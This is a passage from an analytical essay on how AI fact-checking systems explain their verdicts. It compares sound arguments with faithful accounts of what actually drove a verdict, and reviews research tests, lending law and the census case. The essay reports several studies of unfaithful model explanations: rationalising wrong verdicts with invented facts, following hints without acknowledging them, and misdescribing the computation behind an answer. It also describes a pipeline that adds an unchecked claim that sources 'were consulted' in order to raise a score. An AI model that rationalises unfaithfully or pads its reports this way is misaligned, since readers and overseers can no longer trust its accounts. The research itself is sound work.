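One of the claims was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The evidence included a Facebook page on which the church's senior pastor referred to social distancing. When the label on that page changed from low to high, the model switched from "supports" to "refutes", which was correct, and it reported 95 percent confidence both times. An explanation that quoted the pastor would have been a sound argument for "refutes" but would have left out the label that changed the verdict.

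Outright reversals made up only 13 to 40 percent of the changes in the main test. For one of the Qwen3 models, 78 percent of the changes were moves to or from "not enough evidence", and an editor might reasonably want a system to withhold a verdict when its sources look weak.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. When Su and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model further, the share of verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5 to 15.0 percent, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.0 to 65.1 percent. The training data probably contributed, since every training claim with a low-rated source was false.

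A model can also ignore its evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that supported it. They then repeatedly deleted the cited sentences and asked again. A model that relied on those sentences should switch to "not enough information", but models often kept the verdict and cited something else. When they deleted the sentence supporting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, one model cited an unrelated sentence.

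Deng and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on facts memorised in training than on the evidence they were given. Some of the persistence may be legitimate, because a second sentence can support the claim as well as the first, and the team found that standard datasets don't mark every such sentence. Relying on memory does little harm in the Queen example, but memory is a poor source for this month's unemployment rate. The explanation would still cite the official table, even if the verdict came from memory.

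Both teams found these faults by changing the input and rerunning the model, without reading any explanations. This considerably weakens the argument from shortcuts. Someone needs to know what drives the verdicts, but that could be a developer running tests, and the published explanation could still be only an argument for the verdict. A publisher could also run the label swap on each claim and print whether the verdict changed.

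Bias is a harder case for the soundness standard, because many fact-checking scales use graded ratings. Suppose one politician claims to have built 40 schools and a rival claims to have built 40 clinics, and the records show 37 of each. A system rates the first claim "mostly true" because 37 is close to 40, and the second "false" because 37 is not 40. Each explanation has a true premise from the right source and a defensible inference. If the speaker's party caused the difference in ratings, only a faithful explanation or a comparison of the two verdicts would show it.

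### What a convincing text is worth

Readers will never check most of the explanations they see, and some claims are too technical for them to check at all. For those claims they have to judge the system instead, and a convincing explanation helps them only if the system's explanations are less often convincing when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose the same invented system, which gets 80 of every 100 verdicts right, has no checker. If it writes a convincing text for 95 percent of the right verdicts and 70 percent of the wrong ones, readers see 76 convincing texts for right verdicts and 14 for wrong ones. A convincing text then raises the chance that the verdict is right from 80 percent to only about 84 percent.

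With rates of 90 and 30 percent, the counts are 72 and 6, and the chance that a verdict is right is about 92 percent. The odds that a verdict is right start at 4 to 1, and the gain depends on the ratio between the two rates. A ratio of 95 to 70 multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and a ratio of 90 to 30 multiplies them by 3. If a system wrote equally good explanations for right and wrong verdicts, the ratio would be 1, and a reader who couldn't check the explanations would learn nothing from them about whether the verdict was right.

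Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied a small model that fills in the words of its answer in any order instead of writing from left to right. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the instructions put the justification first. Devasier then forced wrong verdicts on it and let it write the rest. It justified the wrong verdict in 56 percent of cases, usually with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts, and contradicted the verdict in the other 44 percent.

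Putting 56 percent in place of 70 in the example would raise the figure from 84 percent to about 87. That is probably too high, because a model that has made its own mistake has some reason, good or bad, for the wrong answer, and may produce an argument for it more readily than for a wrong answer forced on it. The 56 percent also does not measure how many texts would convince people, because another language model did the sorting.

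Faithful explanations could produce the better pair of rates. If 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts came from the wording of the claim and 6 from misreading a table, only the 6 would still have convincing explanations. A faithful explanation of the other 14 would be something like "claims worded like this are usually false", which would convince hardly anyone. Some right verdicts would also lose their convincing explanations, because a model can reach the right answer from wording. If it did so for 8 of the 80, 72 would keep theirs.

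Reporting what drove the verdict exposes bad reasons only if readers can recognize them. "Claims worded like this are usually false" looks like a bad reason, but many readers would accept "The source has a low reliability rating," although Su and colleagues treat it as a shortcut when it decides the verdict. "The rate rose last year" also looks like a good reason unless someone checks the table and finds that the rate didn't rise.

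A strict check of the arguments can have the same effect. If a checker rejected the same 14 texts and wrongly rejected 8 good ones, the result would again be 72 and 6. Faithful explanations need a checker too, because someone who has tested the model has to confirm that they are faithful.

A faithful explanation also gives evidence of how the system will handle the next claim. A sound argument about the 50-year claim settles only that claim, while a true report that the system compared the figures gives some reason to expect that it will compare them again. The usual reply is that a track record is better evidence. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that researchers establish a model's reliability by counting its errors on test cases, which works whether or not anyone understands the model.

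A track record is good evidence as long as new claims resemble the old ones. If 90 of 100 test claims containing "lowest in" are false, the phrase-matching model scores 90 percent on them. In a year when unemployment really does reach record lows, most such claims will be true and the score will drop sharply. People can also exploit a shortcut deliberately. *Truth over Tricks*, a 2025 study of misinformation detectors, found that language models can make texts more positive or negative on request, which is a reason to worry about any detector that relies on tone. Huang and Grote accept that models often do well in training and then fail in use, but they cite work suggesting that better data and automatic warnings about unfamiliar inputs are more efficient remedies than explanations.

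### Holding the operator to account

The operator of a fact-checking system chooses its model, sources and instructions, and can tell it to disregard certain sources. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok once had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system with such an instruction could still cite only accurate sources.

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person it affects has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They distinguish this from recourse, which is knowing how to get a better decision next time. Much research on explaining algorithms concentrates on statements such as "the loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". Huang and Grote argue that these serve recourse better than contestation. Such a statement is an inefficient way to find out that the lender has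 the applicant's income wrong or has miscalculated.

They propose letting people submit a limited number of their own variations to the model. This would suit fact-checking well. A politician whose claim a system has rated "false" could resubmit it in different words, or under a rival's name, and see whether the verdict changes. She can already dispute the published argument on its merits, so she needs this test only if she is complaining that the system treats her differently from other people.

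### Why lenders must give the real reason

American law already requires lenders to explain credit refusals faithfully. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses a loan has had to give the applicant the principal reasons, and the duty applies whether a person or a scoring formula made the decision. In its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

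Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the requirement to two purposes. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. If a lender refused an applicant because of her race, and her income was also low enough to justify a refusal, a letter citing her income would give a good reason but hide the real one. The notices were also meant to help applicants improve their finances and correct mistakes in their records, and a reason that played no part in the decision would lead them to fix the wrong thing.

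The CFPB stated in 2022 that the notice requirement applied fully to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that statement in 2025. A 2026 rule removed a test for lending policies with discriminatory effects. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notice requirement itself did not change.

A rule that demands true reasons can leave it unclear which ones to report. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points to her risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One bank's proposed method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But if the borrowing figure were a clerical error, correcting it would remove all 4 points, and the notice would not prompt her to check it.

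The precedent fits some parties to a fact-check better than others. A refused applicant usually cannot show independently that the lender should have approved her, because that depends on the lender's policy. But someone reading about unemployment can look up the rate. The politician with 37 clinics is closer to the applicant, because the system's verdict against her was discretionary and she would like to know why.

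### The census question

In 2018, US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to put a citizenship question back on the census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) called the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained" but still refused to accept it.

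The internal records did not fit the explanation. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing showed that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director's first attempts to get another agency to request the data failed, and Ross finally contacted the Attorney General himself. The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to his department, reasoning that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

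Here an adequate argument failed almost entirely because it was not the real one. A language model that writes a justification to fit a verdict is also, in effect, finding the best rationale for a decision already made elsewhere.

But the Court required less than full faithfulness. It repeated that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, and that political considerations routinely influence such decisions. Ross lost because the stated reason appeared to have played no part. By that test, the 3.8 percent text would be acceptable if the model's verdict depended on both the figure and the wording, but not if it depended on the wording alone.

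The majority was also narrow. Willamette Law Online's case summary, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), lists only four justices as joining Chief Justice Roberts on this point. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an "otherwise adequate rationale". He feared that opponents of every policy would now allege hidden motives. The majority itself called the circumstances unusual, and it had over 12,000 pages of internal material to work from. Few readers of a fact-check will have comparable material.

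The Court also stressed that the evidence before Ross allowed more than one reasonable choice. When a decision-maker has that freedom, the public can judge how he used it only if it knows his real reasons. A fact-checker comparing 3.8 with 3.9 percent has no such freedom, but it has some when it chooses between "mostly true" and "false" in the case of the 37 clinics, or decides which of two conflicting sources to rely on. The census case supports requiring faithful reasons mainly for verdicts that involve such choices.

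### Faithful accounts that help nobody

A complete account of why a large language model gave a verdict might list thousands of small influences, and no reader could use it. Huang and Grote cite critics who doubt that lay people can interpret even simpler explanations without some knowledge of statistics and the subject.

The lending rules avoid much of this difficulty because they require little. A lender must name the factors but need not say how or why they counted, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. When accuracy and clarity conflict, the lender must choose accuracy. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must include it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

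A credit score is easier to report on, though, because it has a fixed list of named inputs. A model reading free text has no such list, and Shanklin and colleagues show that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A short faithful notice seems more realistic for things the operator can change one at a time, such as the speaker's name, the source labels or the evidence. It could report which of these would have altered the verdict.

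Even a perfectly faithful explanation may leave the reader's question unanswered. Oh and Jin (2026) make a similar point about scientific models in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They distinguish a real process *f*, a model *h* that predicts its outcomes, and an explanation *g* of the model. Reliability tests compare the predictions of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness tests compare *g* with *h*. Neither test, however strict, shows that *h* works the way *f* does.

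The faithful text about the claim's wording has the same limit. A publisher that printed only faithful explanations would sometimes print no argument, so faithfulness can't replace soundness even if all four arguments for faithfulness are right.

### When the reader can check

An argument that someone has fully checked stays sound whatever produced it, so faithful explanations help less when the reader checks more. In the earlier example, the system writes a convincing text for 76 right verdicts and 14 wrong ones. A reader who accepts all of them is wrong 14 times in 90. If she instead opens every source, searches for contrary evidence and catches all but one of the bad texts, she is wrong once in 77, and faithful explanations could at best save her from that one mistake. For a reader who checks nothing, they could prevent 8 of the 14 mistakes, if the bad reasons looked bad.

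Most readers are somewhere in between. They can confirm a cited figure, but they depend on the system to search for sources and choose between conflicting ones, so a true account of those steps is useful to them. A record of the process and the reason for preferring one source would often be enough.

Checking an explanation's claims doesn't reduce the need for faithfulness in the same way for a regulator, or for an editor responsible for thousands of verdicts, because they are asking about the system. An editor could check the texts on the 37 schools and the 37 clinics and find no false statement in either. To learn whether the speaker's party affected the verdicts, she would have to swap the two politicians' names and run the system again.

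## Tests on models: whether soundness and faithfulness can be measured and how they come apart

Soundness seems easier to measure than faithfulness, because a grader needs only the claim, the evidence and the explanation. But grading by hand is slow, and the article-writing task at the 2026 CheckThat! lab had 1,158 test claims, so researchers leave most of the grading to software. The software either compares the explanation with a journalist's or checks its statements against the evidence.

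### Comparing an explanation with a journalist's

ROUGE, a common measure of resemblance, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. Suppose a journalist explains the unemployment verdict by writing "The claim is false because the rate was 3.8 percent four years ago." A system that writes "The claim is true because the rate was 4.8 percent four years ago" matches 11 of the 13 words and scores 0.85 on a simple version of ROUGE, although its verdict and figure are both wrong. "Unemployment stood at 3.8 percent in the oldest of the five annual figures, below today's 3.9" is sound, but it matches only 4 words and scores 0.31.

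In *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) found a further weakness in scoring explanations by their resemblance to journalists' texts. They collected 6,451 explanations from PolitiFact and 1,838 from the British site Full Fact. PolitiFact's journalists tend to begin by restating the claim, so on average 65 percent of a claim's wording reappears in the explanation, compared with 26 percent at Full Fact. A program that wrote "It is not true that" and copied the claim would score well against PolitiFact's texts without explaining anything. Even a perfect measure of resemblance would give low scores to some good arguments, since a claim can have several sound refutations and the journalist printed only one.

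### Checking each statement against the evidence

The other method uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a program classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. To grade an explanation, the software splits it into statements and checks each one against the evidence. The unemployment table entails "the rate was 3.8 percent four years ago" and contradicts "the rate rose last year". It neither entails nor contradicts "the government has changed how it counts the unemployed", so the software would mark that statement as unsupported.

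NLI programs make a fair number of mistakes, though most studies that counted them used texts other than fact-checks. *Writing Like the Best* (2025), which deals with expository writing, compared the program's labels with those of three experts and found them 83.7 percent accurate. At that rate, the program would misjudge about one statement in six. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared NLI scores with human ratings for 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best score had a correlation of only 0.304 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, the coherent and plausible sentences with no basis in the source that a fluent writer is especially likely to produce.

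The result can also depend on which model wrote the text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested whether NLI could identify the verdict a written rationale supported, using rationales from language models that grade other models' answers. The NLI program agreed with human annotators on 95 percent of one model's rationales and 54 percent of another's. The samples were small, at 24 to 39 rationales per model, but the gap is wide enough that two fact-checkers with equally good explanations could get quite different scores.

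The closest test on fact-checks is a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025). Marinov had a small Llama model explain PolitiFact claims, then added one to three irrelevant or unsupported sentences to each explanation. Of four automatic measures of grounding, two responded somewhat to the additions and none detected them reliably. Average scores on one measure, which uses a language model as the grader, were nearly perfect whether the system's verdict was right or wrong. Marinov ran that measure on a much smaller model than its designers had used, so this is weak evidence about how well a strong grader could do.

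Even a flawless checker of this kind would show only that a statement is grounded, so it would pass "recorded crime rose by only 4 percent" although that statement omits the change in how the police count fraud.

Some researchers instead ask a large language model to grade the verdict and explanation together. *FACT-AUDIT* (2025) does this on a ten-point scale and reports a "justification flaw rate", the share of all tests in which the verdict was right but the justification was poor. If a system gave 12 wrong verdicts in 100 tests and justified 8 of its correct verdicts poorly, its flaw rate would be 8 percent. A plain accuracy score would count those 8 as successes. The phrase-matching model's sentence about 3.8 percent would not add to the flaw rate, because it is sound as an argument.

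High grades from such a judge may not show that explanations are sound. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *REFLEX*, adjusted a model's internal activations so that its explanations agreed better with the verdicts it predicted. ChatGPT, acting as the judge, gave these explanations an average soundness score of 4.83, compared with 4.73 for explanations that ChatGPT had written after being given the true verdict. But Kong and colleagues' model scored only 65 out of 100 on the verdicts, so it got many of them wrong, and a wrong verdict cannot have a sound explanation if the evidence against it is available. The judge was probably rewarding coherence. It did rate the explanations written from the true verdict as less misleading, which suggests that a grader does better when told to compare the text with the right answer.

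### Arguing for a verdict that someone else reached

In some tasks, such as the CheckThat! article task, systems receive the verdict as an input and only have to argue for it. The organisers average four scores for each article. One measures whether it entails the article that professional fact-checkers wrote, two measure the precision and completeness of its citations, and one measures how much of the supplied evidence it covers.

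Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe an entry that came third of nine, averaging 0.428 against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. Their method, which they call verdict anchoring, puts the fact-checkers' rating in the prompt and has the model write an explanation that leads to it. On 200 development claims, the anchored prompt raised the average to 0.430, from 0.313 with a plain prompt. Nearly all of the gain came from citations and coverage. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210, while entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. They suspect that a model that does not have to work out the conclusion has more capacity left for keeping track of its sources. On the final test their entailment score was 0.295, no better than the baseline's 0.298, so giving the model the rating did little to help it reproduce the fact-checkers' argument.

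Part of the high score comes from sentences that the language model did not write. If the article mentions a source file without citing it properly, a separate program adds the citation at the end. The program also adds a sentence saying that documents an earlier step had set aside as empty or irrelevant "were consulted but could not be accessed". Truong and Tian say that these steps serve the scoring and do not check whether a source supports anything. But the step that sets documents aside compares the claim with only the opening of a long document, so it can reject a readable article. The added sentence would then be a false statement about the process that readers cannot check, but it would still raise the coverage score.

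Personalised explanations separate the verdict and the text even further. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite a fact-check for a particular reader. The model takes as input the claim, the evidence, the verdict, an existing explanation and a profile of the reader's age, education, news habits and style of thinking. One reader might get the verdict and the shortest sufficient support, while another might get a step-by-step account of what each piece of evidence shows.

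Wen and colleagues use a second language model, the fidelity auditor, to check whether each rewrite keeps the meaning of the verdict, whether the evidence supports its factual claims, and whether it overstates what the evidence establishes. These checks cover much of soundness, but they don't include a search for evidence that the original explanation left out. They also don't test whether the text gives the actual reasons for the verdict, and in this study they couldn't have, because the verdicts came from existing collections of fact-checks. A service that applied the method to its own verdicts could give ten readers ten different reasons for one decision, and all ten could pass the audit. By the soundness standard, that would be as acceptable as a teacher choosing a different proof for each pupil.

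The study also shows that better-grounded rewrites are not always more plausible. Wen and colleagues tested 271 claims with ten invented readers each, played by language models. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites passed the fidelity check 83 percent of the time, and the simulated readers preferred them to the original in 83 to 86 percent of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites passed 99 percent of the time but won only 78 percent of comparisons with one of the three simulators. A version trained only on the best-liked rewrite in each case won slightly more often than the full method (91 against 90 percent), but its fidelity fell from 93 to 88 percent. No human readers took part, and in a small check, 41 percent of the simulated readers' single choices changed when the options appeared in a different order.

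### Changing the input and running the model again

Testing faithfulness requires running the model more than once. In a test that Atanasova et al. introduced in 2023, the tester inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the added word changes the model's answer but the explanation does not mention the word, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that a model could pass the older test by copying the whole input into every explanation. Its explanations would always mention the inserted word but would not show which words influenced the answer. Siegel et al. therefore measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 if not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation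 mentions the inserted word and 0 if not. The older test reports the average of *M* over the cases where *I* = 1, and the newer one reports the correlation between *M* and *I*.

Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the verdict, and the explanations mention 10 of those 20 words and 20 of the other 80. The older test gives 0.5, and the correlation is about 0.22. Explanations that copied the input would score a perfect 1 on the older test, but their correlation would be undefined because *M* would never vary.

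Siegel and colleagues ran such tests on 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 20,000 insertions in each of three sets of commonsense questions. Larger models scored as more faithful. Models trained further to follow instructions were not clearly better than models that imitated human explanations, and much of the apparent difference came from length, because longer explanations mention more words of both kinds. None of the questions were fact-checks, and a random adverb is a poor stand-in for the influences an editor worries about, such as the speaker's party. Failing the test is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing it shows only that the explanation did not miss these particular words.

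A tester can also make the stated reasons false and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports this test for programs that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The researchers edited each rejected patient's record so that the program's stated reasons for rejection no longer held, and discarded edits that contradicted the rest of the record. The best ordinary language model reversed its decision in only 65.0 percent of cases, and a purpose-built matching program did so in 48.9 percent. Some of the patients who were still rejected may have failed another condition that the program had not listed, which would make its explanation incomplete, a lesser fault than inventing a reason.

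The same researchers avoid the problem with a system that turns the record and the trial's conditions into formal statements and computes the decision from them, so the listed conditions determine the result. A fact-checker could do this for the unemployment claim by extracting the rates and comparing them with ordinary code. The explanation would then be faithful about the comparison, although the extraction would still depend on a language model. The method seems hard to extend to claims that require judgment, such as whether 37 schools is close enough to 40.

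Training can also help. Deng and colleagues found that verdicts often stayed the same when the cited sentences were deleted, and then trained models with such deletions. They report that this made the verdicts depend more on the evidence, with no loss of accuracy.

### Describing a decision and determining it

An explanation can describe a decision accurately without having influenced it. If the figure-comparing model labels the claim false and then writes that the rate was 3.8 percent four years ago, its explanation is faithful, but deleting it would not change the verdict, which came first. Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict can influence the verdict but still omit factors that had more influence.

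Researchers edit a model's reasoning to test whether it influences the answer. *RFEval* (2026) adds reasoning that argues against the model's position and lets the model continue. The output counts as faithful only if it changes in response and its reasoning and answer form one consistent argument. The test is practical because it needs only the model's text, but it cannot detect a cause that the text never mentions.

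Devasier's experiments show how far influence and description can differ in a diffusion language model, which can fill in its answer in any order. LLaDA-8B judged 500 real-world claims with evidence supplied, and got 86.2 percent right when asked for the verdict before the justification. It settled on its verdict so early that the justification hardly affected it in normal use.

Devasier then reversed the procedure by supplying a justification and letting the model fill in only the verdict. When given justifications it had written for wrong verdicts, with words such as "true" and "supported" masked, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. With the dataset's human-written justifications, accuracy rose to 97.1 percent. The verdict therefore depends strongly on the justification when it is supplied first. This experiment alone does not show that the justifications were the model's real reasoning,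 because they normally came too late to have determined the verdict.

Making the model write its justification before its verdict made the verdicts worse. Accuracy fell from 79.2 percent to 71.9 percent when Devasier held back the verdict until the model had written nine-tenths of its justification instead of half. The model often had the right verdict early and changed it as mistakes built up in the justification. In one of Devasier's examples, the evidence confirms that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court but contains no date. The model invented one and so rejected a true claim about when the Senate confirmed her.

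This matters to a publisher who wants faithful explanations, because the obvious remedy is to have the model write its reasoning first and base its verdict on it. Here, doing so lowered accuracy by 14 points. I would not generalise the figure, since it comes from single runs of one small model of an unusual type, whose justifications were limited to about 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Two conventional models of similar size were about as accurate whether the reasoning or the verdict came first.

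### When two measures disagree

Testers can measure the faithfulness of a highlighted passage in several ways, and the measures may not agree. Suppose a model reads several passages and gives the verdict "false" with a confidence of 0.90 (an invented number). One explanation method picks passage A as the one that mattered most, and another picks passage B. The tester runs the model on each passage alone, and then on everything except that passage.

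| Passage | Confidence from the passage alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Confidence without the passage | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the passage, so a small loss means that the passage alone is nearly enough to produce the verdict. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the passage is removed, so a large loss means that the verdict depends on the passage. A is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, and B by comprehensiveness.

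Such numbers could easily arise if A is the official unemployment table, B is a newspaper's correction, and the model also reads the newspaper's original article, which wrongly reported a 50-year low. The table alone is nearly enough for the model to answer "false". Without the correction, the article contradicts the table and confidence collapses. The correction still rebuts the article if the table is removed.

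Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third that tests how well numerical importance weights predict changes in the model's output. They do not regard this as measurement error, because a highlighted passage may mean "this was enough" or "without this the verdict would have been different", and requiring accuracy does not settle which meaning is intended. The meaning has to be chosen according to the explanation's purpose, as it is in loan refusals. Their proof concerns highlights and numerical weights, but a sentence beginning "because" has the same ambiguity, and a fact-checking service that printed one would have to decide what it meant before anyone could test it.

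### Verdicts that come from the claim

The phrase-matching model has real counterparts. Schuster and colleagues found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) that models given only the claims in FEVER performed competitively with the best models given both claims and evidence. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still compare performance with and without evidence.

*Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) applied a finer version of this method. The study evaluated five systems on four datasets and measured how much each piece of evidence contributed for three of them. The software keeps the claim fixed, removes different combinations of evidence, reruns the system each time, and divides the final score among the pieces. Any part of the score it cannot assign to a piece of evidence goes into a remainder.

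Suppose the figure-comparing model gives "false" a score of 0.90. The software might attribute 0.75 to the unemployment table and 0.05 to other passages, leaving a remainder of 0.10. For the phrase-matching model, the remainder would be close to 0.90. Bussotti and colleagues warn that the remainder also includes the model's default tendencies, so it doesn't measure only reliance on the claim.

On real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, the remainder dominated for every label in two of the systems, both small models the team had trained for fact-checking. In one of them, the most influential piece of useful evidence never contributed more than 0.2 to a "supports" or "refutes" verdict on any dataset. In the other, on Wikipedia claims with only two possible labels, "refutes" verdicts came mostly from the evidence, but "supports" verdicts came mostly from the remainder, as if the system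 accepted any claim it found no reason to reject. An explanation of those "supports" verdicts that quoted a confirming sentence could be sound but would misdescribe how the system worked.

The third system, a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters, relied more on its evidence. Because each run took a lot of compute, the team reran it only 100 times per explanation instead of 500, and they treat this finding as a rough indication.

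The remaining two systems were commercial models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. Bussotti and colleagues asked them to name the evidence they had found useful. Claude's answers agreed best with the human annotations on four of the five test sets. This is a good result for soundness, because it means the model pointed to evidence that bears on the claim. We don't know whether the answers were also faithful, since running these models hundreds of times per claim was impractical and nobody measured whether the named evidence affected the verdict.

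### Explaining a model's doubts

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains why a model is unsure of a verdict, whereas most explanations defend one. CLUE first measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For three labels with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.11. For 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is about 1.08.

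CLUE then finds pairs of phrases that the model's attention weights link strongly, one from the claim and one from the evidence, or one from each of two pieces of evidence. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three strongest pairs go into the prompt, and the original model gives its verdict and explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those phrases while it writes.

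To test the explanations' faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random words and checked whether the explanations mentioned words that changed the entropy more often than words that did not. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than the others. CLUE without steering gave correlations of 0.005 to 0.089, and steering raised them to between 0.020 and 0.102.

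This is a clear improvement on ordinary prompting, but the best result is still close to zero. By Sun and colleagues' conversion, 0.102 means the explanations were about ten percentage points more likely to name an influential word than an uninfluential one. The method also picks its phrases by attention weight, which is an unreliable guide to what influenced a model.

The steered texts were more faithful, but the 12 raters slightly preferred the texts written without steering. Sun and colleagues call this a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. They think the steered texts probably read less naturally because they stick closely to the extracted phrases, some of which are fragments. If so, a better extraction method might remove the trade-off. The preference itself is uncertain, since the raters were few and often disagreed. The result also concerns only the model's doubt.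 A text could accurately report which conflict made a model hesitate but misreport why it chose "false".

### Conditions for faithful written reasoning

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a fact-checker could publish that reasoning as the explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it does not count as an explanation without further checks. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning and estimated that 21.7 percent relied on it as an account of how the model worked. They set four conditions that written reasoning should meet.

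For a model's reasoning to be faithful, its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must also depend causally on the steps, not on something they leave out. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres, which has a perimeter of 30. A model given a false hint that the sides add up to 32 might work through the geometry properly, copy 32 at the end and never mention the hint. Third, the reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical influence but not necessarily every computation.

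Barez and colleagues call their last condition soundness, meaning that each step follows correct standards of reasoning, such as logic or legal rules. This differs from a sound case for a verdict. They say the condition is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they contradict this by treating all four conditions as jointly necessary. Suppose a model reasoned that "the rate fell last year, so the claim is false", and wrote exactly that. The text would fail on logic, since a fall last year does not show that the rate was ever lower, but it would accurately describe the model's reasoning. It seems better to drop the condition from the definition of faithfulness and judge the quality of the reasoning separately.

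Barez and colleagues collect failures of faithfulness from other studies, some of which are easier to detect than others. Some are visible in the text. In one case, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without comment, so its answer could not have come from the steps as written. Detecting others requires rerunning the model with a changed prompt. When researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually followed it but acknowledged it only about 25 and 39 percent of the time, respectively. These models are from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

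Detecting the hardest cases of unfaithfulness requires access to the model's internals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its computation found that it partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked for its method, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. The explanation was coherent and the answer was right, so neither reading the text nor checking the sum would have revealed that the explanation didn't match the computation.

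### What people can check today

The possible checks differ mainly in the access that they require.

| Question | What the checker needs | Who can do it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support each statement? | The explanation and its sources | Any reader; software, with frequent errors | Evidence that the explanation leaves out |
| Is important evidence missing? | An independent search | A fact-checker, an expert or the speaker's rival | Whatever that search does not find |
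| Does new wording or a different speaker change the verdict? | Repeated answers from the system | The operator; outsiders, if the service allows it | Influences that nobody thought to vary |
| Does the verdict change without the cited evidence? | Control over what the system reads | The operator; researchers, if the model is open | Another passage that supports the same verdict |
| Does the verdict follow the written reasoning? | The ability to edit that reasoning | The operator; researchers, if the model is open | Causes that the reasoning never mentions |
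| How did the model compute the answer? | The model's internal values | The developer; researchers, if the model is open | Parts of the computation that they cannot trace |

The first two questions concern soundness, and outsiders can answer both for any published fact-check whose sources are open. Automatic checkers reduce the work, but they do little about missing evidence, and the results so far don't justify relying on one alone.

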